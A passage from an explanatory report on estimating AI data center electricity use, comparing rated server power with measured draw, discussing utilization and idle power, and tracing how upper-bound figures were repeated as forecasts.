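The estimate for 100,000 chips assumed 10.2 kW per server, which is Nvidia's rating for a server with eight H100s. Researchers who metered such servers during heavy AI training found that the servers drew about three quarters of that on average.

### How a rating is built

A server contains GPUs, ordinary processors (CPUs) that coordinate them, memory and storage, network hardware and fans. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, write the server's power, Y, as the sum of what these parts draw. Since no part can sustain more than its own maximum:

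Y = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ ≤ P₁,max + P₂,max + … + Pₙ,max

The rating is the sum on the right. A server draws that much power only when every part is at its maximum at the same moment. This seldom happens during training because the parts work partly in turn. The GPUs calculate, then wait while the network carries their results to other GPUs or memory supplies new data.

Each H100 has a TDP of 700 W, so eight of them account for 5.6 kW of the server's 10.2 kW maximum. The other 45% is for the rest of the server. Mytton, in *How useful is GPU manufacturer TDP for estimating AI workload energy?*, says treating such maximums as the actual draw is a common error, and suggests 75% of the rating as a rule of thumb, with a wide range around it.

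A single chip can briefly exceed its TDP without overheating, so the rating is not a strict maximum. *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2024) studied Microsoft servers with eight A100s, the generation before the H100. In a production cluster, the GPUs in one server together peaked as much as 500 W above their combined TDP. But the researchers' test server, rated at 6.5 kW, never drew more than 5.7 kW on any job tested.

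### Measurements on H100 servers

Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, measured the power drawn by one server with eight H100 chips at Brookhaven National Laboratory. They took the readings at the unit that feeds power to the rack, so the figures include the fans and everything else in the server. They trained ResNet, which classifies images, and also a system that answers questions about images, built on the language model Llama 2 13B. They also ran stress tests to push the hardware as hard as possible.

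| Job | Median power | Share of rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Idle | 1.86 kW | 18% |
| ResNet, 512 images at a time | 4.68 kW | 46% |
| ResNet, 4,096 images at a time | 6.26 kW | 61% |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.92 kW | 78% |
| Stress test, GPUs only | 7.97 kW | 78% |
| Stress test, GPUs and CPUs | 8.43 kW | 83% |

The highest reading during training was 8.42 kW, and the highest in any test was 8.48 kW, which is 17% below the rating. The Llama job kept the GPUs 93% busy on average, so a more demanding job would be unlikely to draw much more power.

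The two ResNet runs show why power alone is not enough to judge energy use. The small-batch run drew less power than the large-batch run, but it used 123 kWh instead of 30 kWh because it took more than 26 hours instead of about 5.

Latif and colleagues tested only one server with one kind of cooling, and they sampled its power only once a minute. Newkirk and colleagues therefore added results that a cloud company, Sustainable Metal Cloud, had submitted to MLPerf, a standard set of AI benchmarks. Those runs used up to 64 servers, with readings about every two seconds. The more frequent readings showed a higher peak, 8.76 kW, but the averages hardly changed. A version of GPT-3 training on 64 servers averaged 7.67 kW per server. The highest average in the dataset was still the Llama run at Brookhaven, at 7.79 kW, or 76% of the rating.

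### How wrong each shortcut is

Analysts without a meter usually multiply the length of a training run by a rating. Some use the server's rating, which counts every part at its maximum. Others use only the chips' TDP, which leaves out the rest of the server. Meta uses the second method when it estimates the carbon footprint of its Llama models. Newkirk and colleagues compared both with measured energy use, and with a formula that they had fitted to the data:

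| Power assumed for each server | Usual direction of error | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Server rating (10.2 kW) | Too high | 36.8% |
| TDP of eight chips (5.6 kW) | Too low | 27.3% |
| Fitted formula | Either | 11.5% |

The two errors are almost the same as ratios, a factor of 1.37 for the server rating and 1.38 for the chips' TDP, although the chip method looks better here. Over a larger set that included runs not used for fitting, the chip method was more accurate, with an average error of 21.8% against 42.4% for server ratings. The formula's error on the new runs was 5.4%.

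For language models, the formula is:

average power = 1.86 kW + 6.89 kW × log x ÷ (5.11 + log x)

Here x is the number of FLOP that each server does in one training step, and 1.86 kW is the idle power. The curve is very flat for large models. With base-10 logarithms, a thousandfold increase in x, from 6 × 10¹⁵ to 6 × 10¹⁸, raises the average power only from about 7.1 to 7.3 kW. An analyst who knows that a server is training a large language model can therefore estimate its power quite well without knowing much about the model.

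Newkirk and colleagues apply this to an imaginary cluster of 20,000 H100s that trains a model for 90 days. Including cooling and electrical losses, the cluster would use 49 GWh at 7.3 kW per server and 68 GWh at the rated 10.2 kW. The 19 GWh difference is about as much electricity as 1,800 US households use in a year.

All of these runs used H100s, and the largest used 512, while companies train their biggest models on tens of thousands of chips. The 76% figure is a good estimate for a well-used H100 server, but it is less certain for newer chips and larger clusters.

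### Other jobs and newer chips

Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, measured the power draw of servers at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado ten times a second. Each server has four H100s and two CPUs. They calculated its rated power, 3.52 kW, by adding up the ratings of those six parts, leaving out fans, memory and network hardware, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with Newkirk's.

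In separate stress tests, the GPUs, rated at 700 W each, averaged 668 W in one and reached 696 W in another, and the CPUs, rated at 360 W each, averaged 339 W. If all six processors did this together, the server would draw 95–98% of its rating. But when the servers did real work, answering a stream of requests with Llama 3 70B, their power leveled off at 2.8 to 2.9 kW, about 80% of the rating, however fast the requests arrived.

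Vercellino and colleagues then used the measurements to simulate whole data centers, leaving out cooling. A site with 10 MW of rated equipment, running a mix of training and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), peaked at about 7.3 MW even when every server was busy. A 1 MW inference site peaked at 0.8 MW. The 7.3 MW figure is probably too low for a site built to train the largest models, because it is based on only two kinds of job, and in the fine-tuning job each GPU processed only one example at a time.

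The gap between rating and draw varies more for single chips. Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026), in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, tested Nvidia's B200 and B300. On some image-processing jobs the B300 drew only 36–53% of its 1,100 W rating, but on another job both chips drew 95–97% of their ratings.

GPUs running the same model can draw very different amounts of power depending on how people use it. *WattGPU* (2026) covers inference with 42 language models. When the GPUs processed a batch of requests prepared in advance, most of them drew close to their TDP whichever model they ran. When requests arrived over time, as they do in a chat service, assuming TDP gave an average error of 190%, so the assumed power was typically almost three times the true figure. Part of that gap is due to utilization, because the GPUs spent some of the time waiting for requests.

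### How Meta fits 83,000 chips into 150 MW

A company that builds a large data center can't afford to be as approximate as an outside analyst. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe how Meta planned a 150 MW site with about 83,000 GB200s, Nvidia chips that can each draw up to 1,200 W. The supply of power was fixed, and Meta wanted as much computation from it as possible:

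total performance = performance per chip × (power budget ÷ power per chip)

"Power per chip" here includes each chip's share of the power used by the rest of the rack and the network. Lowering the chips' power limit slows each one down but leaves power for more of them. In Meta's simulations, lowering the limit from 1,200 W to 1,000 W reduced each chip's performance by 5% but raised the whole cluster's by 9%. At 900 W the cluster's gain shrank to 6%, because each chip lost 12%. Meta settled on 960 W, 80% of the maximum.

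Meta then worked out how much power to set aside for each rack of 36 chips. The chips came to 34.6 kW at their new limit, and the CPUs and their memory to 3.6 kW. For other parts, Meta multiplied each one's maximum power by the share it expected that part to use, such as 90% for the switches that connect the chips and 60% for solid-state drives. With losses in the power supplies, the total was 56 kW. Meta cut that by roughly a tenth because the parts were unlikely to peak together, and set aside 49.2 kW. Without these reductions, the figure would have been 72.1 kW.

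An outsider who used the higher figure, 72.1 kW per rack, would get an impossible answer. At 36 chips to a rack, 83,000 chips fill about 2,300 racks, which would draw 166 MW. That is more than the site's supply, even before counting cooling or networking between racks. At 49.2 kW per rack, the racks need about 113 MW.

Once the racks were running, Meta checked its assumptions and found that the sensors in the racks' power supplies were wrong too, consistently reading higher than an oscilloscope and the sensors on the electrical panels upstream. Ardestani and colleagues think the manufacturers designed them to read high as a precaution. Using the 70th percentile of each minute's readings instead of the maximum brought them into line with the panel readings. With that correction, Meta could raise the power limit from 960 W to 1,020 W per chip, which improved performance by 2–3%.

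A measured figure therefore also needs checking, including where the meter was and whether it recorded peak or average power. The rating needs a different check, because the operator may have capped the chips' power below the limit on the specification sheet.

### When the higher number is the right one

Meta didn't lower the limit to save electricity. Ardestani and colleagues write that the chips and the building cost far more than the electricity, and that leaving power unused costs even more in lost computation. They consider the 5–10% of the site's power stranded by uneven placement of equipment a problem. To use more of the power, Meta built software that lets the chips run faster when there is power to spare and slows them only when an electrical device approaches 97% of its limit.

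So the 76% applies to server ratings, not a site's capacity. Multiplying Meta's 150 MW by 0.76 would count the gap between rated and actual power twice, because Meta has already filled that gap with extra chips. The distinction also matters when estimating the number of chips from a site's power.

Training leaves operators less unused power to reclaim than inference does. Patel and colleagues found that Microsoft's production training clusters peaked at 97% of their provisioned power, leaving about 3% headroom, while inference clusters peaked at 79%, leaving about 21%. An earlier version of the study, *POLCA* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2023), put the training headroom at about 10%. *Lit Silicon* (2025) also describes training as using nearly all the power provisioned for it.

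The difference comes from timing. In a large training run, thousands of GPUs calculate together and then pause together to exchange results, so their peaks add up. An inference server draws the most power while processing a user's prompt, which it can do all at once, and less while generating the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. But servers receive prompts at different moments, so one server's peak usually coincides with another's lull.

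The 97% is compatible with the 76% from Newkirk and colleagues because the 97% is a cluster's peak as a share of provisioned power, while the 76% is a server's average as a share of its rating. During training, peak power can be far above average power. Patel and colleagues saw a cluster's power change by as much as 37.5% of the provisioned amount within two seconds. Newkirk and colleagues calculate that the power drawn by a cluster of 80,000 chips could swing by about 24 MW in 20 milliseconds.

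Swings like that can damage equipment and destabilize the local grid. Meta keeps its site's power steady by running meaningless calculations on the chips during the pauses, which draws up to about 800 W per chip and raises the average. If other companies do the same, the average draw of large training clusters will be closer to the peak than it was in the small clusters that researchers have measured.

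People who plan grid connections need the peak draw. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) uses both peak and average draw in one model. Each eight-chip H100 server draws 7.3 kW on average and at most 8.5 kW. The model sizes the power supply for 8.5 kW per server, then allows for cooling in the hottest hours and adds a 5% margin. For 100,000 GPUs this comes to about 131 MW, although the servers average only 91 MW. The 1,500 W per chip in the earlier Llama 3 example is also closer to a planning figure, so the 42 GWh calculated from it is probably too high.

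Even for planning, rated power can be too cautious an assumption. Brookhaven designed its racks for five servers at the rated 10.2 kW each, or 51 kW in all, plus a safety margin. At the highest power Latif and colleagues measured, six servers would draw 50.9 kW, so a sixth would fit without using the margin. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) finds a similar spread for a simulated inference site with 240 servers, where estimates of peak power range from 0.75 to 1.19 MW depending on the method.

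Utilities seldom know whether the number they have been given is rated power or the power a site will actually draw. One grid planner told Newkirk and colleagues that this was the biggest problem in working with AI training sites. When a company announces 100 MW of rated equipment, the planner asked, "how much demand is that really?"

### Correcting the estimate for 100,000 chips

For annual energy use, the average is the right number. Replacing the rating with 76% of it changes the estimate as follows:

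| Step | At the rating | At 76% of the rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power of 12,500 servers | 127.5 MW | 96.9 MW |
| Energy over 8,760 hours | 1.12 TWh | 0.85 TWh |
| With a PUE of 1.145 | 1.28 TWh | 0.97 TWh |

The 2026 study by Newkirk and colleagues gives 70–80% as the usual range for large-scale training, which would put the answer between 0.90 and 1.02 TWh. Network switches outside the servers would add to that total, as would the machines that store and prepare data. In Meta's plan, the network took 8% of the site's power, and supporting equipment added 10% to what the AI servers used. The corrected figure is also still based on all 12,500 servers training at full intensity every hour of the year.

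## Utilization: how much of the capacity is used

Servers spend part of the year waiting for work, repairs or users. Analysts allow for this by multiplying by a utilization figure, but people use that word for at least five ratios:

| Quantity | Meaning | Typical figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Server utilization | Average computing intensity over a year, as a share of the maximum | 80% for training (LBNL's assumption) |
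| GPU utilization in monitoring tools | Share of a chip's processing units that are active | Up to 100% |
| Model FLOP utilization (MFU) | Useful operations per second ÷ peak speed | 35–45% for training |
| Load factor | Average power ÷ highest power actually reached | 90% (a common assumption) |
| Capacity utilization | Average power ÷ capacity of the site or its grid connection | About 50% (a rough estimate) |

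One training cluster can have all of these values at once. Smolaks (2025), in *GPU utilization is a confusing metric*, explains that the monitoring figure doesn't distinguish calculating from moving data, so a GPU can show 100% while doing no computation. Moving data also takes much less power than matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation in AI models.

MFU is the right ratio for estimating computation, but it is misleading for estimating electricity use. A server running at 40% MFU can draw more than 40% of its rated power, because a chip waiting for data still uses a lot of electricity. The H100 servers that researchers metered averaged about 76% of their rated power during heavy training. The LBNL formula for average power uses server utilization rather than MFU.

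### Where LBNL's figures come from

A training cluster's server utilization is an average over idle time, active training at close to 100%, and periods of communication in between. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* assumes 80% for training and 40% for inference. Both figures came from conversations with industry experts, and according to the report, there was "little-to-no measured data" to check them.

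Experts later told LBNL that 40% was much too high for inference. Companies install enough servers to handle peak demand, so many are lightly used the rest of the time. Smith and colleagues therefore switched to the 2024 report's assumption for conventional servers in companies' own data centers, where utilization rises gradually to 20% in 2030. They kept 80% for training.

LBNL's new figure for inference utilization is half the old one. The 2024 report varied inference utilization only between 37.5% and 42.5%, so its uncertainty range was well above the value LBNL adopted next. Several experts support the new figure, but like the old one it isn't a measurement, and LBNL took it from a different kind of server.

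This assumption will matter more over time because LBNL expects inference's share of AI server power to rise from about 65% in 2024 to about 80% in 2030. Weighting the two utilization figures by the 2030 shares gives an average of roughly 32% for all AI servers.

### How much power an idle server draws

In the formula, a server at 20% utilization is idle for 80% of the year, so the result depends heavily on its idle power. LBNL assumes that an idle server draws 20% of its rated power, because the H100 server at Brookhaven drew 18%.

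Some industry experts think idle power is much higher than 20% of the rating in commercial use. They told LBNL that operators may change a server's power settings so that it can respond quickly, and suggested that idle power could reach 50%, especially for inference. A hardware architect at a major chip manufacturer supported the 20% figure but didn't confirm that it still holds after customers install and configure the servers. Smith and colleagues tested 30% in their high-inference scenario but didn't test the 50% that the experts suggested.

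Part of the disagreement may be about what "idle" means. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, recorded the power of 756 GPUs at a university every second for 31 days. They distinguish a GPU with no program loaded from one that has a program loaded but is doing almost nothing. In one job, an L40S GPU, which has a maximum power of 350 W, drew about 35 W (10% of maximum) with no program loaded and about 110 W (31%) with an inactive one. In a separate test, they left a loaded GPU inactive for 34 minutes, and its power didn't fall to the level of a GPU with no program loaded.

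Inference servers usually keep a model loaded so they can answer immediately, which makes the higher level more relevant to them. The measurements make 20% look low for inference, but they don't give an idle figure for a whole H100 server, because they cover only the GPUs, and only 24 of the 756 were H100s.

Lei and colleagues also replayed records of requests to commercial AI services on their own L40S GPUs. The GPUs were loaded but inactive 14% of the time with one set of chat requests and 76% of the time with a set of coding requests. They were therefore active between 24% and 86% of the time, more than LBNL's 20%. But an active GPU isn't necessarily working at full intensity, and the replays used a single small model on a fixed number of chips.

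Even an accurate utilization figure may not be enough to work out power. In another experiment, Lei and colleagues concentrated requests on a few of eight GPUs and lowered the clock speeds of the others. This used 56% as much energy as sharing the work equally among all eight, while average utilization hardly changed. However, the 95th-percentile response time rose by 80% or more.

### Finishing the estimate for 100,000 chips

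The 12,500 servers in the running example draw 96.9 MW when working, at 76% of their combined rating, and 25.5 MW when idle, at 20%. With LBNL's utilization figures, the average power is:

Training: (96.9 MW × 0.8) + (25.5 MW × 0.2) = 82.6 MW

Inference: (96.9 MW × 0.2) + (25.5 MW × 0.8) = 39.8 MW

Multiplying by 8,760 hours and a PUE of 1.145 gives the annual energy:

| Estimate | Average server power | Energy in a year |
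| --- | --- | --- |
| Rated power all year | 127.5 MW | 1.28 TWh |
| Training at 80% utilization | 82.6 MW | 0.83 TWh |
| Inference at 20% utilization | 39.8 MW | 0.40 TWh |

If LBNL's assumptions are right, the naive estimate is too high by a factor of about 1.5 for a training cluster and 3.2 for an inference cluster.

Using 76% for inference is an assumption, because the measurements behind it come from training. LBNL's 2024 report used 70% for all AI servers because some jobs don't keep the hardware fully busy. Using 70% here lowers the inference estimate only from 0.40 to 0.38 TWh, and the training estimate from 0.83 to 0.77 TWh.

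Utilization and idle power make a larger difference to the inference estimate:

| Utilization | Idle power, as a share of rating | Energy in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 20% | 0.40 TWh |
| 30% | 20% | 0.47 TWh |
| 40% | 20% | 0.54 TWh |
| 20% | 30% | 0.50 TWh |
| 30% | 30% | 0.56 TWh |
| 20% | 50% | 0.71 TWh |

Doubling utilization from 20% to 40% increases energy use by only 36%, because idle servers already draw power. Raising idle power by ten percentage points increases energy use more than raising utilization by ten points. At 50% idle power, the inference cluster would use almost as much electricity as the training cluster while doing a quarter of the work.

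The row with 30% for both has the same values as LBNL's high-inference scenario. The cluster's energy use rises by 40% in this case, compared with 20.6% for LBNL's national total, which also includes training and conventional servers.

### Whether AI agents keep chips busier

LBNL's utilization figure for inference is low because LBNL assumes that demand follows people's habits. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, could change that pattern by working through the night. Data from 2026 show that some inference clusters are very busy, but not whether agents are the reason.

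*Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026) describes a platform that runs agents on more than 10,000 GPUs. On weekday nights, requests fell to 17.6% of their daytime level, so they still followed a daily cycle even with agents. But GPU utilization fell only from 74.8% to 61.4%, and GPU power stayed at 80% of its daytime level. If computation had fallen as much as requests, nighttime power would have been about 44% of the daytime level, according to LBNL's formula with 20% idle power.

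Both utilization figures are more than three times LBNL's 20%, but they may not measure the same thing as LBNL's figure. If they come from ordinary monitoring tools, a GPU handling a few requests could register as almost as busy as one handling many. The platform is also a single provider, with no figures from before it ran agents.

Other records from 2026 show uneven demand. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) finds daily and weekly cycles in demand throughout a year of data ending in early 2026. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) covers 24 hours of use of three agent applications, including 35,037 sessions with a coding agent. The sessions spent far more time paused than executing, partly because agents waited for users to think or approve a step. The GPUs may still have been busy, since a chip can serve one user while another user's session is paused.

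These findings are a good reason to test inference utilization well above 20%, but they don't provide a new average for the industry.

### Load factor and the use of grid connections

Many grid planners assume that a data center uses nearly all of its capacity. The utility Duke Energy told North Carolina regulators in 2024 that data centers operate at "a consistent load factor" all day, every day of the year. *Grid Capacity Expansion under Data Centers and Electrified Manufacturing Large Loads* (2026) assumes a load factor of 90%.

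In *The Puzzle of Low Data Center Utilization Rates* (2025), Norris argues that people confuse load factor with capacity utilization. A high load factor means that a site's demand stays close to its own peak, but that peak may be well below the site's capacity. If a site peaks at 80% of its capacity and has a load factor of 90%, it uses 72% of its capacity on average:

0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72

A 500 MW data center running at full capacity for all 8,760 hours of a year would use 4.38 TWh. Applying the 90% load factor directly to the capacity gives 3.94 TWh, while the correct calculation gives 3.15 TWh. At a capacity utilization of 50%, the site would use 2.19 TWh.

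Evidence suggests that many data centers use far less than their full power, though they are commonly believed to run close to it. People understandably believe this because AI chips are expensive and their owners want to keep them busy. Nvidia's design guides also state that its systems "operate at or near peak utilization continuously when running AI workloads", which Smolaks calls a half-truth at best.

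Norris gives several reasons for the low figures besides the gap between rated and actual power. Operators install spare equipment in case something fails. Companies also request extra capacity for growth, then take months or years to use it. Large training runs stop often because the GPUs work in step, so a single failure can stop all of them. Meta's 54-day run for Llama 3 405B was interrupted 466 times, about once every 2.8 hours.

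Some of the best evidence comes from the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid. Its *Long-Term Hourly Peak Demand and Energy Forecast* (2025) compares the power that data centers requested with the most they used. Sites that entered service from 2022 to 2024 peaked at an average of 49.8% of their requests. Their average use must be lower, and with a load factor of 90%, it would be about 45% of the requests.

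Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues, in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, examined meter data from 54 Texas data centers. Among sites with at least 4.5 years of data, the highest demand leveled off after two years at an average of 40–50% of the authorized grid connection. On a typical day, demand peaked at about 20% of the connection in the first 1,000 days, rising to 30% by the end of the data. The paper calls this daily figure a "capacity factor", which normally means average output divided by capacity, so a reader could easily mistake the daily peaks for averages.

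The Texas results may not apply to new AI sites. Only six of the 54 data centers were large AI facilities, and 13 were cryptocurrency mines, which often use less power when electricity is expensive. The data end in August 2025, so any site with 4.5 years of data was operating by early 2021, before the boom in generative AI.

### From terawatt-hours to grid capacity

LBNL's figure of 148 GW of grid connections in 2030 depends on a capacity utilization of 50%:

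649 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours = 74 GW on average

74 GW ÷ 0.5 = 148 GW of interconnection capacity

Smith and colleagues say that the 50% figure is not well documented, and attribute the unused half mainly to redundancy and maintenance. The capacity estimate is very sensitive to this figure, since the same 649 TWh would require 165 GW of connections at 45% utilization but only 103 GW at 72%. Data center companies are trying to raise utilization.

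More energy use doesn't always require more capacity either. In LBNL's high-inference scenario, data centers use 782 TWh, or 89 GW on average, but they have the same equipment as in the reference case, so their connections stay at 148 GW and utilization rises to 60%. An analyst who assumed 50% utilization again would get 179 GW of connections, 31 GW more than the scenario needs. The opposite mistake, treating the 148 GW as continuous demand, is larger. It would give about 1,300 TWh a year, twice LBNL's projection for the reference case.

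## Upper bounds, scenarios and grid requests read as forecasts

Besides upper bounds, forecasters publish scenarios, which show what would follow from assumptions that may not come true. Neither is a forecast. A reader who wants to know what will probably happen needs a central estimate, the value that the outcome is about equally likely to fall above or below. An upper bound looks like a central estimate when someone repeats it without its conditions, as forecasters themselves sometimes do.

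### If every Google search used AI

De Vries (2023), in *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*, asked how much electricity Google would use if it ran a language model for every search. SemiAnalysis had estimated that this would take 512,821 servers with eight A100s each. De Vries multiplied that by the servers' rated power:

512,821 servers × 6.5 kW × 8,760 hours = 29.2 TWh a year

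Ireland uses about that much electricity. Like the naive estimate for 100,000 chips, the calculation assumes that every server draws its rated power all year. De Vries called it a "worst-case scenario" that was "unlikely to happen rapidly". Analysts expected Nvidia to deliver only 100,000 AI servers in 2023. The 512,821 servers would cost about $100 billion, which, spread over three years, would use up most of Google's profit from search.

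Some press coverage omitted these conditions, at least in headlines. The Next Web's *Google's AI could soon consume as much electricity as Ireland, study finds* (2023) kept the "if" in the text but not in the headline. The omission doesn't seem to come from the press release, because the version in Energy Daily's *Powering AI could use as much electricity as a small country* (2023) includes the words "if every Google search uses AI".

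EM360Tech, a technology news site, wrote that Google's AI could use 85 to 134 TWh by 2027. De Vries had calculated that range for all the AI servers that Nvidia might ship worldwide in 2027:

1.5 million servers × 6.5 to 10.2 kW × 8,760 hours = 85.4 to 134 TWh a year

De Vries considered this projection "more pragmatic" but warned that utilization would probably be below 100%. Scientific American's *The AI Boom Could Use a Shocking Amount of Electricity* reported that the servers would use "at least 85.4 terawatt-hours" at full capacity. The article could say "at least" because 85.4 TWh assumes the server with the lower rating. But full capacity is a maximum, and a reader who overlooks that condition will mistake the figure for a minimum. If these servers behaved like those in the 100,000-chip example, the 85.4 TWh would fall to about 55 TWh for training or 27 TWh for inference, before cooling.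 But the estimate counts only one year's shipments and leaves out servers already running.

Read as a forecast, the search scenario now looks far too high. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), replacing all the world's conventional internet searches with simple AI text queries would take less than 4 TWh a year. That is under a seventh of de Vries's figure, which covered only Google. De Vries had specified "current models and technology", and the IEA estimates that the energy per AI task has since fallen at least tenfold a year. The IEA's figure is also conditional, because it assumes simple text queries. Generating video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy.

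### How "at most 2.9 watt-hours" became a fact

De Vries's commentary also contains a number that spread much further. SemiAnalysis had estimated that ChatGPT ran on 3,617 servers and answered 195 million requests a day. At 6.5 kW each, around the clock, those servers would use 564 MWh a day:

564 MWh ÷ 195 million requests = 2.9 Wh per request

De Vries wrote "at most, 2.9 Wh", and "at most" is correct because the calculation uses rated power. The same commentary also gave an estimate of about 3 Wh based on two other figures. John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, had said that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a search, and Google had put a search at 0.3 Wh in 2009.

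Other reports soon dropped the "at most". The IEA's *Electricity 2024* report, part of which appears in Open Legal Blog Archive's *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024), gives 2.9 Wh per ChatGPT request without it. So does a 2024 paper from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which VentureBeat's *How AI's energy hunger upends its procurement strategy* quotes. The IEA report also states that the 100,000 servers Nvidia shipped in 2023 "consume an average of 7.3 TWh" a year. De Vries had written that they could use "up to" 5.7 to 8.9 TWh, so the IEA's average seems to be the midpoint between two maximums.

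In *Misinformation by Omission*, Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) measured how widely the 3 Wh figure had spread. They read 100 news articles that Google News returned in April 2025 for "ChatGPT energy consumption". Of these, 53 gave that figure or said that a query uses ten times as much energy as a search. Another 22 gave other precise figures, which Luccioni and colleagues think probably came from the same source. All 75 gave their figures without mentioning uncertainty or citing a source, and only five of the 100 articles urged caution or called for more transparency. The imbalance is large, though one search on one date isn't a random sample of the press.

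OpenAI later said that an average query uses about 0.34 Wh, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. The popular figure is about nine times as high. Part of the difference may reflect progress between early 2023 and 2025, so the old estimate wasn't necessarily nine times too high when SemiAnalysis made it.

Luccioni and colleagues traced two other numbers that people quoted without their context. One was a 2019 estimate by Strubell and colleagues that an unusually demanding automated search through many model designs could emit as much carbon dioxide as five cars do in their lifetimes. People took this as the footprint of training any AI model, although the same study included a training job that emitted only 26 pounds. The largest training runs have since exceeded the supposed worst case. Meta reports emissions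 for its Llama 3 models that are about 40 times the five-car figure.

Boston Consulting Group wrote in 2021 that AI could cut global greenhouse gas emissions by "5 to 10%" by 2030, and people promoting AI shortened this to 10%. Luccioni and colleagues could not find a detailed calculation behind either figure.

### The top of the IEA's range for 2026

The best-known forecast in *Electricity 2024* is that data centers, AI and cryptocurrency would together use between 620 and 1,050 TWh of electricity worldwide in 2026, with a base case of just over 800. The IEA estimated that they used 460 TWh in 2022, so the range is about as wide as the whole sector's use that year.

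The IEA's own summary, *Global electricity demand rose moderately in 2023*, says that data centers' total consumption "could reach more than 1 000 TWh in 2026", about as much as Japan uses. It doesn't mention the base case or the low end, and cryptocurrency appears only in an earlier sentence.

Others then restated "could" as a firmer prediction. *IEA report on electricity highlights regional differences in supply and demand*, published by the combustion research organization IFRF, describes electricity use by data centers alone as "expected to rise" to 1,100 TWh. That figure is above the top of the IEA's range, which covers a broader set of facilities. Data Center Dynamics' *Global data center electricity use to double by 2026* gives the range but puts the low end at 650 TWh. Its headline omits "could", although even the base case fell short of doubling.

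2026 is nearly over, so the forecast can be compared with recent data. The IEA now estimates that data centers used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. Another year of the same growth would bring their use to about 570 TWh. This figure probably excludes cryptocurrency. The IEA had begun to leave it out by late 2024, when it estimated that data centers used 240 to 340 TWh in 2022, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *World Energy Outlook 2024*. Adding the 160 TWh for cryptocurrency from the IEA's base case gives about 730 TWh. By this rough estimate, the base case was about 10% too high, and the figure of 1,050 TWh that people remembered was more than 40% too high.

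But one component of the forecast was too low. In *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros (2024) objected that the IEA had AI data centers using only 90 TWh in 2026, an average of about 10 GW. They expected AI capacity to pass 10 GW by early 2025. The 99 AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks probably draw 12 to 16 GW alone, so the objection looks right. Scaling down the IEA's whole forecast would have made its AI figure less accurate.

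Patel and colleagues also complained that some people were still citing an old worst-case scenario in which data centers use 7,933 TWh in 2030. That scenario comes from a paper written before AI chips were widely used. The IEA now projects 950 TWh for 2030.

### An exponential trend extended to 2030

In January 2025, the research organization RAND published *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth*, which estimates that AI data centers worldwide would need 68 GW of power by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030 if the supply of AI chips keeps growing exponentially. TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025* quotes this condition. RAND's newsletter item about the report, *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025), says AI "could" need these amounts but doesn't mention the condition.

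The condition matters more the further the trend runs. Going from 68 to 327 GW in three years takes growth of 69% a year. Slower growth after 2027 gives much lower numbers:

| Growth per year after 2027 | AI power in 2030 |
| --- | --- |
| 69% (implied by RAND's figures) | 327 GW |
| 50% (growth in AI data centers' electricity use in 2025, from the IEA) | 230 GW |
| 25% (the IEA's projected average for 2025 to 2030) | 133 GW |

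These all start from 68 GW in 2027, which is also uncertain. If AI reached that level a year late and then grew at the full 69% a year, it would need 194 GW in 2030.

Progress so far suggests that RAND's 327 GW is well above a central estimate. The IEA projects that all data centers, AI and conventional, will use 950 TWh in 2030, an average of 108 GW. RAND's figures are for capacity, some of which goes unused, but even if data centers used only half of theirs, 950 TWh would correspond to 217 GW of capacity. According to S&P Global, EPRI and Epoch AI estimated AI power in the United States at 5 GW in August 2025 and more than 50 GW by 2030. That is growth of at least 58% a year, not far below RAND's rate, but from a small base.

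It is too early to judge the 2027 figure of 68 GW. Epoch AI's 99 sites have a combined facility capacity of 20.4 GW, 30% of that figure, but they are only part of the world's total. The IEA thinks shortages of chips, electrical equipment and grid connections have made the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely. RAND's later *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) lists such limits, including permitting delays, slow grid connections and a lack of transmission lines.

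Extending a trend can be reasonable. RAND also calculated that a single training site could need 8 GW by 2030 if training computation kept growing as it had. Epoch AI, which allowed for more efficient chips and longer training runs, expects the largest runs in 2030 to draw 4 to 16 GW. RAND's figure falls within that range, though both estimates depend on past growth continuing.

Consultancies have less reason to be careful. Koomey, Schmidt and Das (2025), in *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers*, urge policymakers to investigate claims of "explosive" growth before acting on them. Koomey, who has studied the electricity use of computers since the 1990s, told a reporter that consulting firms often extrapolate a recent growth rate. He added, "You get attention when you make aggressive forecasts" (St. John, *Utilities are flying blind on data center demand*).

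### Several grid requests for one data center

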